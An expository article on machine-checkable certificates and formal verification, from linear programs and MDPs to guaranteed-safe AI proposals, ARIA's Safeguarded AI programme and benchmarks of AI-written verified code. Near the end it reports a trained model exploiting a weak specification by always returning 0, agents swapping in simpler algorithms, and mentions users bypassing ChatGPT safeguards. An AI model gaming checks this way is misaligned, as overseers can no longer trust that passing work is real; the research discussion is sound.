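The solver might return x = 2 and y = 1, for a total of 3. To show that no better answer exists, it also returns the multipliers 2/5 and 1/5. Multiplying the first condition by 2/5 and the second by 1/5 and adding the results gives x + y ≤ 3. The checker only has to do this arithmetic.

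If the weights stop changing, the theorem limits the error of the approximate values to 2λ/(1 − λ) times a number that the program calculates. For λ = 0.9, the factor is 18, so the guarantee can be weak. The proof extends to Scala code. The program took 92 seconds for the ring of 19 computers, but there was no unverified program to compare it with. For larger rings, the linear programming solver found no exact answer. The verification also exposed two oversights in the published algorithm, one of which was that variables created for different parts of the problem could have the same name.

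Certificates can also directly prove bounds on the values of an MDP. Suppose an unverified solver claims that the machine's values are at most 6.5 and 3.3. One round of value iteration turns these numbers into 6.45 and 3.25. Because both fell, further rounds can only lower them toward the true values, so the claim is correct. Similarly, one round raises 6.3 and 3.1 to 6.35 and 3.15, which proves that 6.3 and 3.1 are lower bounds.

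Without a discount, the second test can fail. Suppose a state has one action that stays there and another that reaches the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise fails. A claimed lower bound of 0.9 passes the test because staying gives 0.9 again, but the true maximum probability of reaching the goal is 1/2. Similarly, in a table without distances, the two drawn positions can each justify labeling the other a win. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, also solve the problem by adding distances to the goal. They verified a checker in Isabelle, extended Storm to produce the certificates, and used them to certify the reference results of a standard benchmark collection.

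### A verified plan checker

Classical planning involves neither chance nor an opponent. The task is to find a sequence of actions that leads from a given start to a goal. A checker can test a plan by simulating its actions one by one. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) proves that its checker accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan achieves its goal.

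Even a simple plan checker can have bugs. VAL, a widely used unverified checker, could confuse the fact P(OA, OB) with P(O, AOB), presumably because the names look the same without separators, so it could accept a plan that didn't work. This bug did not show up in tests on competition problems, although VAL crashed on 111 of them. INVAL, another checker, written to follow the definition of the planning language closely, never finished on some problems.

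The definition of a valid plan takes 50 lines in Isabelle, compared with 224 in VAL and 163 in INVAL, although the three support different features. The verified checker was much faster than INVAL and usually about as fast as VAL. On the slowest group of problems, it took up to 5 seconds and INVAL took up to 50. Isabelle translates the verified checker into Standard ML, but the parser and command-line interface are unverified.

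### Two strategies certify a game value

A pair of strategies, one for each player, can certify a game's minimax value. If the maximiser has a strategy that yields at least v against every reply, and the minimiser has one that allows at most v against every move, the value is exactly v. These two strategies together make up the proof behind Knuth and Moore's leaf count.

The literature calls each half a solution tree, but the names are confusing. In *A Minimax Algorithm Better Than Alpha-beta?* (2017), a "max solution tree" is a strategy for the minimiser, because it contains every move at the maximiser's positions.

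A checker would need the rules of the game and the evaluation function, but no search window or transposition table. It would have to confirm that each strategy covers all the opponent's legal moves and that every leaf is on the correct side of v. If it required both strategies to come from the same tree, it would reject the value 2 that Marsland's program returned for position P, because no permissible tree gives P that value.

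### When certificates become too long

These certificates can still be huge. In chess, assuming 35 moves per position, the two strategies for a tree of 40 plies would have more than 10³⁰ leaves. Storing each position only once helps when many lines lead to the same positions, as in an endgame table. Certificates for MDPs need only one or two numbers per state, but even that is too many if each added variable doubles the number of states.

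A plan is usually short, but proving that no plan exists is harder. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) explain in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that a certificate proving that no plan exists, or that a plan is optimal, can be exponentially longer than the problem. For most planning languages, this is unavoidable in the worst case unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, and most researchers believe they are not.

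Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, used a verified translation of planning problems into logic to test a leading planner, and found that the planner sometimes wrongly reported that no plan of a certain length existed. Carefully designed certificates of unsolvability can be short for many problems, and *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning* provides a checker, verified in Lean, for one such format.

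Wang and Abdulaziz study plans whose actions take time. They translate the planning problem into a network of automata with clocks, for which an existing solver can produce certificates. A certificate shows only that the translated problem has no solution, so they also had to verify the translation.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), in which AI agents build the verified checkers, describes the same difference in answer-set programming, a form of logic programming. One can check a proposed solution by inspection, but not a claim that no solution exists or that a given solution is the best.

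### The model has to be right

All these proofs take the model of the problem as given. In chess, the rules determine the legal moves, but the probabilities in an MDP are usually estimates. Suppose running the machine breaks it every time, instead of half the time as in the table. The policy of running and repairing is then worth 5.33 from the working state instead of the predicted 6.4. Servicing the machine every time is worth 6, so the chosen policy is no longer within 0.5 of the best. The solver and its proof are still correct for the model in the table.

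The policies also rely on the program always having the correct current state. A robot that misidentifies a broken machine as a working one would choose the action for the wrong state. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz list problems with partly hidden states as future work.

A checker can't detect a mistake in the model either, because it tests the answer against the same model. *RPX* (2026), a system that checks whether two versions of an optimisation problem are related as claimed, has the same limit. It compares the two numerical models, but someone has to check separately that the models match the original description in words.

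## Proposals for AI systems with proved safety

The model used to verify a plan can be as simple as a table of states and actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar guarantees for much more powerful systems, using models that cover a system's effects on the outside world. The guarantee could be a proof that the system never causes a certain kind of harm, or an upper limit on the probability that it does.

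Researchers who propose AI systems with proved safety argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in the most capable systems. When they wrote, developers of leading models relied mainly on independent tests and on red-teaming, in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Anthropic had begun to classify models by how dangerous their capabilities were. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also depend on conditions staying the same. If other drivers start to behave more aggressively around a self-driving car after it has completed a million miles safely, the safety estimate based on those miles may no longer hold.

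Earlier papers proposed similar ideas. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) suggests building AI systems from separate modules, so that engineers can combine guarantees about the modules into one about the whole. Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry worked on the same problem in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A 2022 version, which Dalrymple and colleagues summarise, contains 15 principles. One difficulty it addresses is that some components have no specification. For example, it is hard to define formally what a camera system must do to recognise every pedestrian, but easy to define a collision. Engineers can therefore specify safety for the whole car and use that to work out what each component must contribute.

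### Three parts, with grades of assurance

A guaranteed safe system needs three things besides the AI. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces evidence that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

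| Part | Level 0 | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| world model | none | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| safety specification | none | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| verifier | no quantitative guarantee | 4: a tool that searches automatically for inputs that make the system fail | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

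For a strong guarantee, the verifier must reach at least level 8. At that level, a testing program can stop after a limited time and report how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not covered. Level 9 requires either an upper bound on the probability of failure that is certain to be correct according to the world model, or a formal proof that failure is impossible. The levels can differ within one system, since engineers can model a car's sensors much more rigorously than they can model the people around it.

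The AI can remain unreadable, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. Reid's proof for the square achievement game divides the work the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues support this approach with the example of chess, whose rules are simpler than any policy that plays it well. A readable model of the world may likewise be easier to build than a readable AI system that acts well in it, though they accept that this could vary by field.

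Under these proposals, the system would also compare its observations with the world model while it runs. If the two disagree, a simpler backup controller would take over, because some systems, such as a self-driving car in traffic, can't safely switch themselves off.

### How far game search matches

Two of the proofs from earlier sections have counterparts to all three parts:

| Part | Alpha-beta | King and rook against king | Self-driving car |
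|---|---|---|---|
| world model | any finite game tree | the rules of chess | roads, weather, vehicles and people |
| specification | the minimax value | checkmate, whatever Black replies | traffic rules and no collisions |
| verifier | Why3, Isabelle or Dafny | Isabelle with Z3 | a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure |

The king-and-rook strategy is the closer match to the car, because its theorem covers the consequences of a way of acting. The theorem holds for every legal move Black could make, so it doesn't need to predict which one Black will choose. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a world model could similarly give a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier should establish safety for all of them.

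This is manageable in chess because a lone king has at most eight moves. A pedestrian can step into the road at any moment, so a car that had to be safe whatever pedestrians did could hardly drive at all. In the planning example, replacing chance with an opponent made constant servicing better than running the machine. The people who build the model therefore have to rule out some behaviour as too unlikely, and the guarantee fails if somebody behaves that way.

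The rules of chess also differ from a model of the physical world because they define the game. Hurd could make a mistake in copying them, but the rules themselves could not be wrong about chess. Nothing plays this role for traffic or the human body, and a model that every expert has approved may still be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including this doubt in the guarantee. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the probability that the system meets its specification is at least

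```
(1 − ε)ⁿ
```

For ε = 0.001, this gives about 90 per cent for 100 steps and 37 per cent for 1,000. Somebody has to estimate ε from observations because it cannot be derived from the proof, and its value may change with conditions.

Alpha-beta avoids this difficulty because its theorem holds for every finite game tree, much like a specification at the highest level of world model. But the theorem covers only the relation between the program's input and its output. A proof about what happens after a car brakes requires a model of the car and the road.

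The specification is a bigger obstacle. Negamax can be specified in two lines, but harm has no agreed definition. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the person who follows it. Developers can specify something measurable instead, such as the number of reported injuries, but a capable system may find ways to reduce the reports without reducing the injuries. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A more capable system therefore needs a more accurate specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further.

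The specification can also contain learned components. At level 4, it uses neural networks to recognise concepts that nobody can define by hand. A theorem about injuries would then apply to whatever the network classifies as an injury, just as alpha-beta returns the minimax value even when the evaluation function misjudges positions. Verifying the network itself would not solve this, because verification tools need a precise property to prove, as they do in Go.

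### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* focuses on the world model. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. He thinks that even with such rules, it would be very difficult to get data about the starting conditions accurate enough to derive strong guarantees. He finds it puzzling that leading advocates have mostly dismissed these limits, which engineers have known about for decades.

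Incomplete knowledge of starting conditions would remain a problem even if science were complete. A chess program has the exact position of every piece, while a medical system can measure only a tiny part of a patient's body. Dalrymple and colleagues partly accept this, noting that a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells.

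In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection to proposals that would require a detailed model of human biology. He compares the necessary progress to a thousand years of microbiology. He says that about 40 per cent of human RNA is still unknown, and that the model would also have to include quantum chemistry.

In response to the claim that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues say that a guarantee can account for uncertainty about the model, as in the formula above. They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes these assumptions explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can challenge a written assumption. But unlike a proof, a real-world test can also expose a false assumption that nobody thought to write down.

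Their third reply is that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that carry out complicated plans reliably, which they argue is possible only if the world is predictable enough to model. This reply is weaker than it looks because a harmful plan needs only one course of action that works, and the system can choose one whose consequences are easy to predict. A safety proof has to cover every course of action that the verifier might approve. Game search has the same imbalance between finding a win and proving that none exists.

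The advocates' case is stronger for narrower guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in certain places, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. If a synthesiser only has to reject sequences on a list, the specification can be a comparison of strings, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection about biology doesn't apply. The machine could still make a dangerous sequence that isn't listed. Preventing that would require a model of which sequences cause disease, to which the objection fully applies.

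Even narrow guarantees depend on the hardware. Attackers have broken some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the computers that ran them. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a proposal to prove properties of chips and sensors from the laws of physics, and to design these devices to erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. This would extend the proof to the hardware, but it would again require physical modelling, at the scale of a chip.

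Hatfield-Dodds also objects that developers who built only AI tools for producing verified software, instead of generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive. He welcomes such tools but doesn't consider them a substitute for work on AI safety. Dalrymple and colleagues don't ask developers to give up general AI, but they acknowledge that developers are tempted to skip costly safety measures. They expect the cost to fall once people have written good specifications and scalable verification tools, because new systems could reuse both. The savings depend on how much of a specification can be reused across systems.

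### A change of direction at ARIA

Dalrymple was the first director of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its goal was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs. ARIA planned a single grant of £18 million for the machine-learning part.

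By late November 2025, the agency had stopped the selection for this grant, shortly before applications closed. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said progress across the last four or five leading models had changed his mind. He now expected that many of the capabilities the grant was meant to develop would arrive soon anyway.

In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, describes it as it stood in May 2026. She reports that the £18 million has gone to open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to build formal models and proofs. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The document sets goals for the tools but names no completed system with a guarantee from the programme. The programme ends in 2027, and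 ARIA reviews new applications every quarter and expects to fund a small number of projects.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because a program's surroundings consist largely of other programs and a processor, which people designed and documented. It also has a precedent in HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that put verified components, including the operating-system kernel seL4, into real vehicles. They withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with a crew. According to Ammann, verification has been held back because the work of proving grows too quickly with the size of the system, and AI could change that.

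### Proofs written by AI

The amount of work is easy to underestimate. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) cites typical ratios of 3 to 10 lines of proof per line of code. The Dafny proof of alpha-beta with a transposition table took about 47 lines per line of pseudocode.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this work language models could take over. They gave nine models formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof. The tasks were in Dafny, Lean, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Each model usually had five attempts per task and saw the error messages from the previous attempt.

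Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, used the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages to make the results comparable:

| Study | Solver | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | best single model for each language | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.2% | 26.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemini-3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |

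The 2026 figures come from different tasks and models, so the lower numbers do not mean that models got worse. The languages rank in the same order in both studies. Dafny automates more of the proof than Lean does, and Verus also requires proofs about machine-level details such as overflow. On an easier task, where the Dafny program already exists and only the proof is missing, the highest score by a single model rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent in the 2025 study.

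These tasks mostly concern single functions. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 43 software projects in Lean, with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications between them. A project counted as solved only if the agent wrote every function and proved every specification. The best agent solved 27 projects. On ten projects, every agent failed, even when given the code and asked only for the proofs. In the unsolved projects, agents tended to prove specifications one at a time instead of building lemmas that many proofs could share.

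The Lean results from 2025 and August 2026 are hard to compare because an agent with full access to Lean's tools has a large advantage over a model with five attempts. Tan found that, with the same model, splitting proofs into smaller goals and repairing failed steps raised the success rate on a small set of Lean tasks from 46.2 to 69.2 per cent.

### Specifications that ask for too little

People who write proofs by hand spend a long time with the specification and often notice its faults. An AI system that receives a fixed specification searches for any program and proof that the checker will accept. If the specification omits a requirement, the easiest program to prove correct may be one that violates it. As proofs become easier to produce, people will also have more specifications to review. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them,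 and part of the programme's money goes to tools that help people audit both.

Tan observed this problem while training a small language model to write verified Dafny programs. The model earned a full reward when Dafny accepted its program and a tenth of that when the program compiled but failed verification. On tasks kept back from training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then inspected the model's answers to five of these tasks at different stages of training. One task came from a programming problem about packing cowbells, but its only postcondition was

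```
result ≥ 0
```

The model's program always returned 0, and Dafny correctly accepted it. In another task, the specification contained a function that calculated the required area, and the model called that function. That program gives the right answer, but rewarding it taught the model nothing about finding the algorithm. Alpha-beta's specification has the same weakness, because plain minimax satisfies it.

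Tan then asked another language model to rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks from Bursuc and colleagues' collection. The filter kept the 1,149 tasks rated reasonably faithful to the original problem, not too revealing and not trivial. It kept 196 of the 677 tasks derived from one large set of programming problems. These counts are only a rough measure of weak specifications, because a language model produced the ratings and the filter also removed tasks that were just easy. When Tan trained the same way on the filtered tasks, the average reward on new tasks peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097.

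Bursuc and colleagues inspected by hand five randomly chosen successes for each language and source, and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations. They reported one large group of Lean tasks separately because its specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38.0 per cent of that group and 17.9 per cent of the other Lean tasks. The groups also differ in other ways, so weak specifications may explain only part of the gap.

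A specification can also define the correct answer without limiting the program's running time. *AxDafny* (2026) reports an AI system that produced verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming-contest problems. When the researchers translated these programs into Python and ran the contest's tests, 6 passed, 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. None failed because of a wrong answer. The translation may have slowed the programs down, but the specifications did not require a fast algorithm. Ye and colleagues also saw agents replace algorithms that were hard to verify with simpler ones that met the same specifications.

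One of the specifications in their collection concerns a bank ledger. In simplified notation, it requires:

```
if accountExists(id, ledger) = false
then getBalance(id, createAccount(id, ledger)) = 0
```

This specification seems to require that every new account start with a balance of zero. But if *accountExists* always returns true, the condition never applies, and *createAccount* can do anything. Stalemate causes the same problem in a careless definition of a chess win. Ye and colleagues reduce this risk by giving functions several specifications that constrain one another.

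They reviewed every specification by hand and also let the AI agents challenge them. An agent could submit a machine-checked proof that no program could meet a specification, or that the reference program was wrong. This exposed several errors that the human reviewers had missed. However, such proofs cannot expose a specification that is only too weak, because the reference program satisfies it. Testing deliberately bad programs, such as one that always returns 0, can reveal some of these weaknesses. If Dafny or Lean accepts one of them, the specification is missing a requirement, but it may still have gaps even if they are all rejected.
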